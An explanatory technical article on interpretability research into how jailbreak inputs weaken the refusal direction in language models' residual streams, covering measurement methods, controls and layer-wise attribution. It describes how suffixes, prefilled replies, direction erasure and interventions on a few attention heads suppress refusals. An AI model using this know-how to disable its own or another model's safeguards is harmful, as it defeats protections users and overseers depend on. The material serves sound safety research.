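# How adversarial inputs weaken safety-related directions in a language model's residual stream

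## What are the residual stream and the refusal direction?

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware or fraud. Some inputs still lead a model to answer a request it would refuse if a user put it plainly, and researchers call such an input adversarial, or a jailbreak. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak by its result. Someone changes a harmful prompt that the model refuses, and succeeds if a judge finds that the reply fulfils the original request.

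That definition covers only the model's input and output text. In between, the model computes a long series of vectors, called the residual stream, which anyone with a copy of the model's weights can record. Researchers who did so found that one direction in the space of these vectors, called the refusal direction, strongly affects whether a model refuses. They also found that some adversarial inputs weaken the vectors' component along this direction.

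Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Closed models probably share the same basic design. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the decoder-only transformer as the standard architecture behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how it built GPT-4 or GPT-5. The mechanisms described below should therefore apply to closed models more reliably than any particular measurement does.

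### One prompt's path through a transformer

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called the token's embedding. The typical mid-sized model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. The embedding is the starting value of a running total, and every layer adds to it twice, once from an attention module and once from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

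Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and a later layer has access to an earlier layer's results only through it. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the two additions in a layer are

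$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $i$ is the token's position in the input and $l$ is the layer, from 1 to $L$. The vector $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$, so $x_i^{(1)}$ is the embedding, and $x_{1:i}^{(l)}$ is the set of activations at positions 1 to $i$. The updates $\mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}$ and $\mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}$ are the vectors that the two modules add, and $\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}$ is the activation between the two additions. The equations leave out the encoding of word order and the normalisation step that rescales the activation before each module uses it.

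In a model with $L$ layers, the final activation is the embedding plus $2L$ updates, or 64 updates for a model with 32 layers. Whatever a module adds stays in the total unless a later module cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some modules do this.

The two kinds of module differ in what they have access to. The MLP takes in the activation at one position and returns an update for that same position. Attention takes in the activations at many positions, and it works through several attention heads in parallel, whose outputs simply add up. For the current position, a head

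1. computes a weight for every position up to and including the current one, with the weights summing to one;
2. extracts a compressed vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, from the activation at each of those positions;
3. averages these compressed vectors using the weights, expands the result to full length and adds it to the residual stream at the current position.

Only attention moves information from one position to another. If the word "malware" is at position 7 and affects the activation at position 20, one or more attention heads moved that information there, perhaps through positions in between.

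After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns each activation into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. To write its reply, the model picks a token using the probabilities at the last position, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

### What a later token cannot change

The subscript in $x_{1:i}$ indicates causal masking, which matters a great deal for adversarial inputs. A head at position $i$ gives weight only to positions 1 to $i$, so a token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but never on later ones.

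The embedding at position $i$ depends only on the token there. The first layer combines it with embeddings from earlier positions, so its output at position $i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. The second layer combines first-layer outputs from positions 1 to $i$, so its output at position $i$ also depends only on those tokens, and the same holds for every later layer.

Adding a string after a harmful request does not change the activations on the words of the request at any layer. The suffix can affect only the activations at its own positions and at those that come after it. Arditi noted in a forum discussion of his results that the component along the refusal direction is high on the harmful words with or without the suffix, and that the two runs differ only afterwards.

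### The final prompt position

Some positions always come after the user's text, because software wraps that text in a chat template before the model receives it. The template is a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that, because of causal masking, only the markers after the user's text can hold information about it, and they can collect information from all of it. The model starts its reply from the last marker.

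Most studies take their measurements at that last token, the final prompt position, or a few tokens earlier. Only the final position's activation can depend on the entire prompt, and the model predicts the first token of its reply directly from that activation. Arditi and colleagues observed that a given model's refusals tend to open with the same few tokens, such as the word "I" for Gemma, so the probabilities for the first token already give a good indication of whether the model will refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) attributes this to training, which it says protects a model largely by making a short refusing opening likely. That training gives much less protection against harmful content once the reply has started some other way.

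In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the closing markers matter by leaving them out. Refusals of plainly harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-Chat 7B, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2-Instruct 7B and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-Instruct 8B. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format, since developers train these models with the markers in place. Most refusals survived, so the closing markers strengthen refusal but are not its only source. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models, a simple linear classifier can distinguish harmful from harmless content using the activations on the tokens that open the assistant's turn.

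### Kinds of adversarial input

Xu and colleagues sort published attacks into seven types by mechanism. Some search automatically over tokens, often producing a suffix that humans can't read. Some use a second language model to rewrite the request. Others place the request inside a role-play, a persuasive appeal or a ready-made template, or approach it gradually over several turns of conversation. Their review excludes attacks that use a prefilled reply, in which someone writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

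As far as activations go, the main thing is where the new tokens stand, because causal masking then fixes what they can reach.

| Kind of input | Where the attacking tokens stand | Activations that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Searched suffix | After the request, before the closing markers | Those after the request |
| Role-play or template text | Before the request, or on both sides of it | Those on the request and after it |
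| Earlier conversation turns | Before the request | Those on the request and after it |
| Rewritten request | In place of the request | All from the first changed token on |
| Reply begun in advance | After the whole prompt | Only those in the reply |

The last row shows an attack that leaves the prompt unchanged. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, began a small Qwen model's replies with a few agreeable words, and refusals of 100 harmful requests fell from 100 to 3. The activation at the final prompt position was identical in both conditions because the added words came after it. A weaker refusal signal at that position therefore cannot explain every successful attack, though it may explain those that change the prompt.

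### Features as directions

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number in it rarely means anything on its own. Researchers usually assume that a property of the input, such as its sentiment or language, corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. It is attractive partly because the residual stream is a sum, so if two modules each add a vector with some component along a direction, those components add too.

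*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Many cases support the weak version, but it is hard to refute, because showing that one feature is not a direction doesn't rule out that others are.

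One case in the survey shows that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. Researchers used linear probes to read the board from the activations of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black versus white stones were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for the current player's stones versus the opponent's reached 99%. The activations encoded the board linearly, but in terms the researchers had not tried first. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation has a definite meaning only for a stated model, place in the model, definition of the feature and set of data.

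*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong hypothesis almost certainly false for these models, but lists refusal among the features for which researchers have repeatedly found a direction that predicts the behaviour and can be manipulated to change it.

### The refusal direction

The standard way to find the direction is to subtract one average from another. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests from public safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They ran each through the model inside its chat template and recorded the activations on the closing markers. For each layer $l$ and each marker position $i$ they computed

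$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}, \qquad \mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

where $t$ is a prompt, $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation it produces, $D_{\text{harmful}}$ and $D_{\text{harmless}}$ are the two sets of prompts, and the bars around a set denote its size. Dividing $r$ by its own length gives $\hat{r}$, a direction of length one. The refusal signal of a new prompt is then the dot product $\hat{r} \cdot x$, though researchers differ over how best to scale and compare it.

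Suppose activations have only two coordinates and average (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives the refusal direction, (1, 0). A new prompt with activation (4, 7) has a refusal signal of 4, which its second coordinate doesn't affect.

Averaging is supposed to remove whatever varies within each set, such as whether a harmful request concerns fraud or burglary. It keeps whatever the harmful prompts share and the harmless ones lack, which can include features unrelated to harm. In the data for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, against 19% of the harmless ones. A "harm direction" taken at the last token of the instruction seems to have picked up this difference, and the study dropped that direction as a point of comparison. The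 closing markers are less prone to this problem because the token there is the same for every prompt, although attention can still bring the difference in from earlier positions.

The subtraction yields one candidate direction for every combination of layer and marker position. Arditi and colleagues chose among them by measuring each candidate's effect on a separate validation set. Adding the candidate to the activations had to produce refusals of harmless requests, and erasing it had to leave the model's output on harmless requests almost unchanged. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent only the opening word of a refusal. Of the remaining candidates, they kept the one whose erasure most reduced refusal of harmful requests.

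The chosen direction came from the final prompt position in 9 of 13 models, and its layer ranged from about a quarter of the way up the model (Llama-2 70B) to more than three quarters (Qwen 72B). Because the selection rule favors directions that affect refusal, an effect on the validation prompts is expected. Better evidence comes from requests not used in the selection, where erasing the directions reduced refusals across all 13 models and adding them made the models refuse ordinary requests.

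*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) instead uses 450 prompts of each kind and fixes its layers in advance, at set fractions of the model's depth. The term "the refusal direction" can therefore refer to vectors from different layers, prompts and positions in different papers.

The method also does not show that the refusal direction represents refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues say that the name describes the direction's function, and that the direction could represent harm, danger, or something with no simple name. Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer nearly all harmless ones, so "harmful" and "refused" are almost the same label in the two sets of prompts, and a difference of averages cannot separate them. Separating them requires cases where the labels differ, such as harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.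 Zhao and colleagues used such cases and found that activations grouped mainly by harmfulness at the last token of the request, and mainly by refusal at the last token of the template. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between a harm direction and a refusal direction in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

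## How is the strength of a refusal signal measured?

Researchers use several measures of how strongly an activation extends along a refusal direction. These measures can give different results for the same activations, so a reported "loss of the refusal signal" depends partly on which measure was used.

### Projection and cosine similarity

The simplest measure is the dot product described above, called the projection. Cosine similarity divides it by the activation's own length:

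$$p = \hat{r} \cdot x, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\hat{r} \cdot x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, and $\lVert x \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the activation's squared coordinates. The projection depends only on the activation's component along the refusal direction, whereas the cosine also depends on its other components.

Suppose a plain harmful request produces a projection of 6 in an activation of length 20. An attack could change these numbers in several ways:

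| Case | Projection | Length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 6 | 20 | 0.30 |
| Attack adds unrelated components | 6 | 30 | 0.20 |
| Attack removes a third of the signal | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Attack lengthens the whole activation | 9 | 30 | 0.30 |

Adding unrelated components lowers the cosine to 0.20, and so does removing a third of the signal, but only the removal shrinks the refusal component. Readers therefore can't tell from a fall in the cosine alone whether the refusal component shrank or the rest of the activation grew. This matters for published results because Arditi and colleagues used the cosine to compare activations at the final prompt position with the refusal direction, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a marked decline in the same quantity under jailbreak prompts. Reporting the projection and the activation's length alongside the cosine would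 distinguish these cases.

The cosine between the activation and the refusal direction can still be a suitable measure, even though it falls when unrelated components lengthen the activation. In many current models, the normalisation step before each module divides the activation by a number proportional to its length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Leaving those weights aside, the refusal component that reaches the next module is proportional to the cosine. If unrelated components lengthen the activation from 20 to 30 while its refusal component stays the same, the next module receives a refusal component one third smaller. This dilution could weaken refusal just as cancelling part of the refusal component could. *READ* (2026), a study of a video model, describes a contrasting case in which an update that only lengthens the activation leaves the model's output score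 unchanged, because the score depends only on the activation's direction.

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) subtracted the average activation on the original requests from the average on the attacked versions, then took the cosine between this shift and the reversed refusal direction. The cosine measures the direction of the shift but not its size. A shift of 0.1 directly against the refusal direction scores 1, the maximum. A shift of 4 against it combined with 12 at right angles scores only 0.32, even if those 4 units were the entire refusal signal.

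### Where zero lies

A percentage loss also needs a starting point. Suppose the projection averages 2 on harmless prompts, 6 on harmful ones and 3 on attacked ones. Measured from zero, the attacked prompts keep 3/6 of the signal, or 50%. But the model answers harmless prompts at an average of 2, so the first 2 units don't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Measured from the harmless average, the attacked prompts keep 1 unit out of 4, or 25%:

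$$s = \frac{p_{\text{attacked}} - p_{\text{harmless}}}{p_{\text{harmful}} - p_{\text{harmless}}}$$

This centred signal $s$ is 1 at the harmful average and 0 at the harmless average. Without centring, a percentage can become meaningless. For example, if the averages were −4 for harmless, 2 for harmful and −1 for attacked prompts, the attacked average would be −50% of the harmful average without centring, while $s$ would be 50%.

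Yu and colleagues found that harmless prompts sit away from zero along the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and noticeably closer to it in gemma-2b-it. This mattered for their experiments that erased the refusal signal. In early trials, setting the component along that direction to zero made the model perform much worse, possibly because it produced activations unlike any the model normally has, so they set it to the harmless average instead. Their measure of the attacks needed no such correction because it starts from a difference between two averages, which cancels any constant offset.

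Averages also hide the spread among prompts. If the signal ranges from 0 to 4 on harmless prompts, an attacked prompt at 3 is within that range even though its centred signal is above zero. Plotting all the prompts, or dividing the difference by their standard deviation, would show the overlap.

### Direct attribution

Since the activation is a sum, its projection is a sum too. At the start of layer $l$,

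$$\hat{r} \cdot x^{(l)} = \hat{r} \cdot e + \sum_{j} \hat{r} \cdot u_j$$

where $e$ is the token's embedding and the $u_j$ are the updates that attention and MLP modules have added at that position so far. An attention update splits further into one part per head. Direct attribution consists of reading off one term of the sum, the projection of a single head's or MLP's update onto the refusal direction.

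Arditi and colleagues measured how much each attention head in a small Qwen model adds along the refusal direction. They picked the eight heads that add most on harmful requests, then measured the same heads with an adversarial suffix after the request. If a head's value falls, the head added less along the direction, whereas a cosine can also fall because the activation vector grew longer. But heads picked for their high values on plain harmful requests have more room to fall than to rise, so a drop under attack should be compared with the drop under a neutral change to the prompt.

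The terms add up exactly to the projection, but a head's term does not measure its full effect on refusal. A head may add nothing along the refusal direction and still supply information that a later MLP uses to add a large refusal component. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports the same limit for its own attributions, which are to the model's next-token predictions, and finds that they overrate late layers. Components in the later half of its model had about twice the direct contribution of those in the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components changed nearly the same share of predictions for the later half (32%) as for the earlier half (29%).

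Later modules may also erase what earlier ones add. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes such erasure in a four-layer model and shows how it makes direct attribution misleading. For example, a head might add 5 along the refusal direction and an MLP two layers later might remove it. If an attack stops the head from adding anything, the MLP has nothing to remove. Direct attribution then shows the head losing its entire contribution, even though the projection after the MLP is unchanged.

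Normalisation causes another error when researchers attribute the model's output scores, rather than a projection, to individual components. The final normalisation rescales the sum of the components, so removing one changes the scale applied to the others. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to hold the scale fixed at its value from the actual run so that the contributions add up.

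Direct attribution can be a poor approximation of a head's direct effect. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared it with the measured direct effect, found by subtracting a head's output from the final activation and recomputing the scores. In a GPT-2 model, the two differed by about 49% of the true effect on average across heads. In a version of the model without normalisation, they agreed exactly. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) found that attribution and measured effects were largely similar for the components it studied, differing mainly in magnitude. Direct attribution is therefore probably better for finding heads worth studying than for calculating what share of a refusal each one causes. To learn a head's effect, researchers have to change its output, for example by patching, and see what the model does.

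### Linear probes

A linear probe also reduces an activation $x$ to one number, but its direction is learned from activations labelled harmful or harmless, or refused or answered. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and an offset $b$ to make the score $w \cdot x + b$ positive for one label and negative for the other. A logistic probe then converts the score into a probability.

A probe's weights usually don't point along the difference of averages. Suppose one coordinate contains a harm signal plus random noise, and another contains only the same noise. Harmful and harmless prompts differ on average only in the first coordinate, so the difference of averages points along (1, 0). A probe can separate the prompts better by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise, so its weights point along (1, −1). An adversarial input that raises only the second coordinate would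 then lower the probe's score without changing the projection onto the difference of averages.

Preprocessing can also change a probe's direction. *EmoRSS* (2026), a method for reducing unnecessary refusals of emotional requests, trains its refusal probe on standardised activations, where each coordinate has its mean subtracted and is then divided by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean shifts only the probe's threshold, but dividing by the standard deviation changes its direction. Dividing each learned weight by the same standard deviation converts the direction back to the original activation space. Projecting raw activations onto the unconverted weights therefore measures them along the wrong direction. For example, if two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1 and the probe gives them equal weight, the direction in the original space is (0.1, 1), about 39 degrees away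 from (1, 1).

If a probe is accurate, a linear formula can recover the label from activations like those in its test data, but later modules may not use that information. A probe that is accurate on plain requests may also be less accurate on attacked ones, which may contain combinations of features that never occurred in training. Even a large drop in the probe's score can be hard to see in its probability. If the score falls from 10 to 5, the probability falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%.

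### Layers, positions and prompts

The measured signal also depends on the layer and token position at which it is read. Using their selection rule, Arditi and colleagues chose the final prompt position for all three Llama-2 models they tested and the fifth from the end for both Llama-3 models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applied the same method to three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The best layer was the same in all three, but the best position was fourth from last in the base model, second from last after supervised fine-tuning, and last in the finished chat model. For Gemma-2 9B and a small Qwen model, neither layer nor position changed between the base and chat versions.

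*COSMIC* (2025) instead evaluates its candidate directions on the 10% of layers where activations on harmful and harmless prompts are least similar. Any rule for choosing layers is defensible if researchers apply it before they look at the attacked prompts. Measuring the signal at 32 layers and five token positions gives 160 chances to find a drop, and reporting only the largest would exaggerate the effect.

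Some studies average over several positions. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) averages activations over the closing markers, or over the whole chain of reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In a separate check on five chat models, *Skin-Deep* (2026) found almost no separation between contrasting sets of prompts at the first token, with an effect size of at most 0.27. Averaging over all tokens gave effect sizes of 1.98 to 4.63. The first-token value is low because causal masking prevents that token from carrying information about the request that follows it. Averaging over a whole prompt is risky for studying suffixes, because added tokens can lower the average without changing the signal on the request. For example, if ten request tokens have a signal of 6 and an attacker adds ten tokens with a signal of 2, the average falls from 6 to 4.

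Researchers must also decide whether to use one direction throughout the model or a separate one for each layer. Arditi and colleagues use a single direction, while Yu and colleagues compute one per layer. With a single direction, the change in projection from one layer to the next equals exactly what that layer added along it. But the model may represent the same feature along a different direction in other layers, and a single direction would then miss it. Separate directions can capture this change, but subtracting one layer's projection from the next then no longer gives the amount added.

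The choice of prompts affects what the direction represents. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) labelled its prompts by whether the model refused them rather than by whether they were harmful, which brings the direction closer to refusal itself. It built the direction from 64 scenes, each worded as a statement and as a question, and fixed the direction before analysing 13 separate cases so that those cases could not influence it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of its sets of prompts, so the refusal signal it measured depends on the kind of request.

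Refusal directions measured from a narrow set of prompts can be incomplete. Yu and colleagues found that some attacks still worked on a model they had trained to refuse even when its refusal signal was removed, often by leading it to answer in another language or in slang. They suggested that their harmless examples, all from the Alpaca dataset, were too uniform and that a more varied set would give better directions.

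Running prompts in batches can also affect the measurement. Software often adds filler tokens, called padding, to make all the prompts in a batch equally long. If the padding comes at the end, code that reads the last position may record the activation of a filler token instead of the final marker. Padding at the start avoids this mistake, but the software must still exclude the padding from attention and number the real tokens correctly.

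### Comparing one model with another

Raw projections have no common unit across models, so a projection of 12 in one model doesn't indicate a stronger refusal signal than a projection of 6 in another. If a model normalises activations before every module and before the output, doubling its embeddings and every update to the residual stream doubles all its projections. Its answers stay practically the same, because normalisation removes the factor of two.

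A similar problem arises between layers, because activations tend to grow as layers add to them. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, divided the length of the unnormalized refusal direction by the average activation length at each layer. For each of three models, they compared versions that differed only in their safety training. In Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning and a preference-based method called ORPO both gave a refusal direction whose relative size peaked in the middle layers and then declined. Yet attacks from one benchmark succeeded 34.3% of the time against the supervised fine-tuning version and 1.2% of the time against the ORPO version, so the pattern across layers doesn't determine how well a model resists attack.

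Models can also respond differently to the same vector. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* added the refusal direction from base Llama-3.1-8B to the activations of the fine-tuned version, which then refused 85% of inputs, more than the base model did. The authors suggest that the fine-tuned version was already closer to refusing. Centring the signal removes differences in scale and offset, but not differences in how strong the signal must be before a model refuses.

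Even models trained the same way differ in which attacks work on them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compared small models by how often each answered the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts. When two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random order of later training data, their results correlated at 0.984. When the pretraining runs used different random seeds, the correlation dropped to 0.811. An attack that lowers the refusal signal in one model may therefore lower it much less in a near-identical one, so a measurement from a single model is weak evidence about its whole family.

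### Controls

Any text added after a request lengthens the prompt, gives the attention heads more positions to attend to, and moves the final prompt position further from the harmful words. To separate these effects from those specific to an attack, Arditi and colleagues ran each of 128 harmful requests three times: alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They also measured the signal on 128 harmless prompts to show how low it normally is when the model has no reason to refuse. Random tokens control for length but not for style or meaning, so a role-play attack would need to be compared with a harmless role-play of similar length.

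Tests that erase the refusal direction need a different control, which is to erase a random direction, because any change to a model's internals may disrupt the model. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) studied whether models recognise that someone else wrote the beginning of their last reply. They found that erasing the refusal direction nearly eliminated this ability. Erasing a random direction also weakened it in most cases, so they concluded that the ability did not depend on the refusal direction alone.

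The choice of random direction also matters. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a uniformly random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, with any given vector, so almost any real pattern will exceed it. Yu and colleagues set a more realistic baseline by mixing their harmful and harmless prompts, splitting them into two random groups and taking the difference between the groups' averages. This baseline reflects ordinary variation among prompts, and the attack shifts aligned significantly better with the reversed refusal direction than with the baseline. The comparison still doesn't rule out that some other systematic feature, such as a prompt's format, would align just as well.

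Failed attacks are perhaps the most informative comparison. If they lower the refusal signal as much as successful attacks do, the drop can't explain why only some attacks work. Yu and colleagues analysed only successful prompts, so their measurements show what those prompts have in common but not how they differ from failed ones.

The comparison also depends on correct labels. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* checked 1,148 replies from four small models and found that an automated judge had labeled 212 refusals as compliance and 10 compliant replies as refusals. About 39% of the replies labeled as compliance were actually refusals. Such errors put failed attacks in the successful group, which makes the difference in refusal signal between the two groups look smaller than it is.

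## How can changes in successive layers add up?

An activation is the sum of a token's embedding and all the updates that layers have added to it so far, so researchers can divide a drop in the refusal signal exactly among a model's layers. This shows which layers add less of the signal in an attacked run than in a run without the attack. Researchers need further experiments to find out why, because quite different processes can produce the same figures.

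### An exact ledger

Let $u^{(l)}$ be everything that layer $l$ adds at the final prompt position, attention and MLP together. As in direct attribution, the projection after the last layer, $\hat{r} \cdot x^{(L+1)}$, is the embedding's projection plus the terms $\hat{r} \cdot u^{(l)}$ for all the layers. Now run the model on a plain harmful request and on an attacked version of it, mark the attacked run with a prime, and subtract one sum from the other:

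$$\hat{r} \cdot x'^{(L+1)} - \hat{r} \cdot x^{(L+1)} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \hat{r} \cdot \big(u'^{(l)} - u^{(l)}\big)$$

The embedding cancels because both prompts end with the same template token, so the total gap is exactly the sum of the gaps in the individual layers. Some older models, such as GPT-2, also add a vector for the token's position, which leaves a small extra difference if the attack changes the prompt's length.

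Here is a made-up example with six layers and an embedding whose projection is zero:

| Layer | Added on plain request | Added on attacked request | Gap in this layer | Gap so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.6 | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.4 | −2.1 | −4.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −5.3 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −5.9 |
| Total | 7.5 | 1.6 | −5.9 | |

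The attacked request ends with about a fifth of the plain request's refusal signal, although no single layer accounts for much more than a third of the loss. The signal in the attacked run keeps rising until layer 4, where it reaches 1.9, so someone who looked only at that run could miss that the signal was already 4.1 lower than in the plain run.

The final activation equals the starting activation plus every layer's update, but the same is true of any quantity that changes in steps. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, points out that even a network without residual connections can be written as a sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on all the others. The sum also doesn't predict the effect of a change. If someone adds a vector $v$ to the stream at layer 10, the final activation doesn't simply shift by $v$, because every module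 after layer 10 receives a different input and computes a different update.

The ledger for a token position also records a change in the layer where it reaches that position, which may be much later than the layer where it began. Suppose the activation on a suffix token changes in layer 3, and an attention head in layer 10 copies that change to the final prompt position. The ledger for the final position then shows a gap in layer 10 but none in layer 3.

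### Three processes with the same total

A layer can lower the signal by adding a component that points against the refusal direction. In the example, layers 5 and 6 do this and together subtract 0.3. A layer can also lower the signal, relative to the plain run, by leaving out a refusal component that it normally adds. Such omissions account for the other 5.6 of the loss. The sign of a layer's update shows which of the two the layer as a whole did, but one head's supporting update can still mask another head's opposing one.

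Some layers work against refusal even when nobody is attacking the model, so a negative entry does not prove an attack. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) studied 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They treated each intermediate activation as if it were the final one and compared the resulting scores for words typical of refusal with those for words typical of compliance. They measured an update's contribution as the change it made to this comparison, and subtracted its average contribution on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. In the instruction-tuned models, the negative contributions added up to 1.2 times the positive ones for attention and 0.32 times for MLPs. A negative entry under attack therefore has to be compared with the same layer's entry in the plain run.

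The remaining possibility is that an attack changes only what layers 1 and 2 add, and the later layers then add less because they receive a weaker refusal signal. This would produce the same table as an attack that interfered with all six layers separately.

To distinguish the two cases, researchers could take layer 2's update from the plain run, patch it into the attacked run, and let the later layers recompute. If the attack had weakened each layer independently, the final signal would rise by the 0.5 that layer 2 had lost, from 1.6 to 2.1. If layer 2's loss had caused all the later losses, the signal would recover to 7.4, leaving only layer 1's loss of 0.1.

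Weng and colleagues ran a related test in the other direction. They changed attention updates early in the model, which shifted the final refusal score, and then repeated the run while resetting the later MLP updates to their original values. This removed a substantial part of the shift, much more than a matching reset of later attention updates did. Much of the early change's effect therefore came through the changes it caused in later MLP updates. Because the early change was made directly to the model's internals, the test shows that refusal can depend on such knock-on effects, but not how much of the loss in an actual attack comes from them.

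A small early change can be enough to stop a model from refusing. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied two Llama chat models and found attention heads, mostly in early layers, that contribute less to the refusal signal when an attack succeeds. Intervening on eight of these heads, out of 1,024 in each model, raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0% to over 95%. They describe this as a sufficient route to compliance and add that real attacks may take others. To find the heads, they traced the refusal direction backwards through the layers with a linear calculation that leaves out normalisation, so the tracing is approximate. The intervention is stronger evidence because it measured the effect on the models' responses.

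### From one layer to the next

A short derivation separates what an attack adds in each layer from what the model does with the changes already there. Let $\delta^{(l)} = x'^{(l)} - x^{(l)}$ be the difference between the two runs at the final prompt position as layer $l$ begins. The layer's update depends on the activation at that position and on the activations at earlier positions, which we can call the context $c$. Writing the update as $F_l(x, c)$ gives

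$$\delta^{(l+1)} = \delta^{(l)} + \big[F_l(x', c') - F_l(x, c')\big] + \big[F_l(x, c') - F_l(x, c)\big]$$

This is still exact because the two middle terms cancel. The first bracket is the layer's response to the difference that has already built up at the final position. The second bracket, which we call $b^{(l)}$, is a new change. Attention introduces it because the earlier positions hold different tokens, and the MLP in the same layer may then transform it.

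The approximation comes in with the first bracket. If $\delta^{(l)}$ is small, the bracket is close to $J_l\,\delta^{(l)}$, where $J_l$ is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each coordinate of the update changes per unit of change in each coordinate of the input. So

$$\delta^{(l+1)} \approx (I + J_l)\,\delta^{(l)} + b^{(l)}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. It stands for the residual connection, through which the existing difference passes on by itself. Since $\delta^{(1)} = 0$, applying the formula layer after layer gives

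$$\delta^{(L+1)} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{L} (I + J_L)(I + J_{L-1}) \cdots (I + J_{k+1})\, b^{(k)}$$

The fresh change at the last layer, $k = L$, is not multiplied by anything. Every earlier fresh change passes through all the layers after it, and each of those layers may enlarge it, shrink it or change its direction.

For refusal, the component along $\hat{r}$ is what counts. Let $d_l = \hat{r} \cdot \delta^{(l)}$ be that component and $\delta_\perp^{(l)}$ the rest of the difference, at right angles to it. Then

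$$d_{l+1} \approx \underbrace{(1 + \hat{r}^\top J_l\, \hat{r})}_{g_l}\, d_l \;+\; \hat{r}^\top J_l\, \delta_\perp^{(l)} \;+\; \hat{r} \cdot b^{(l)}$$

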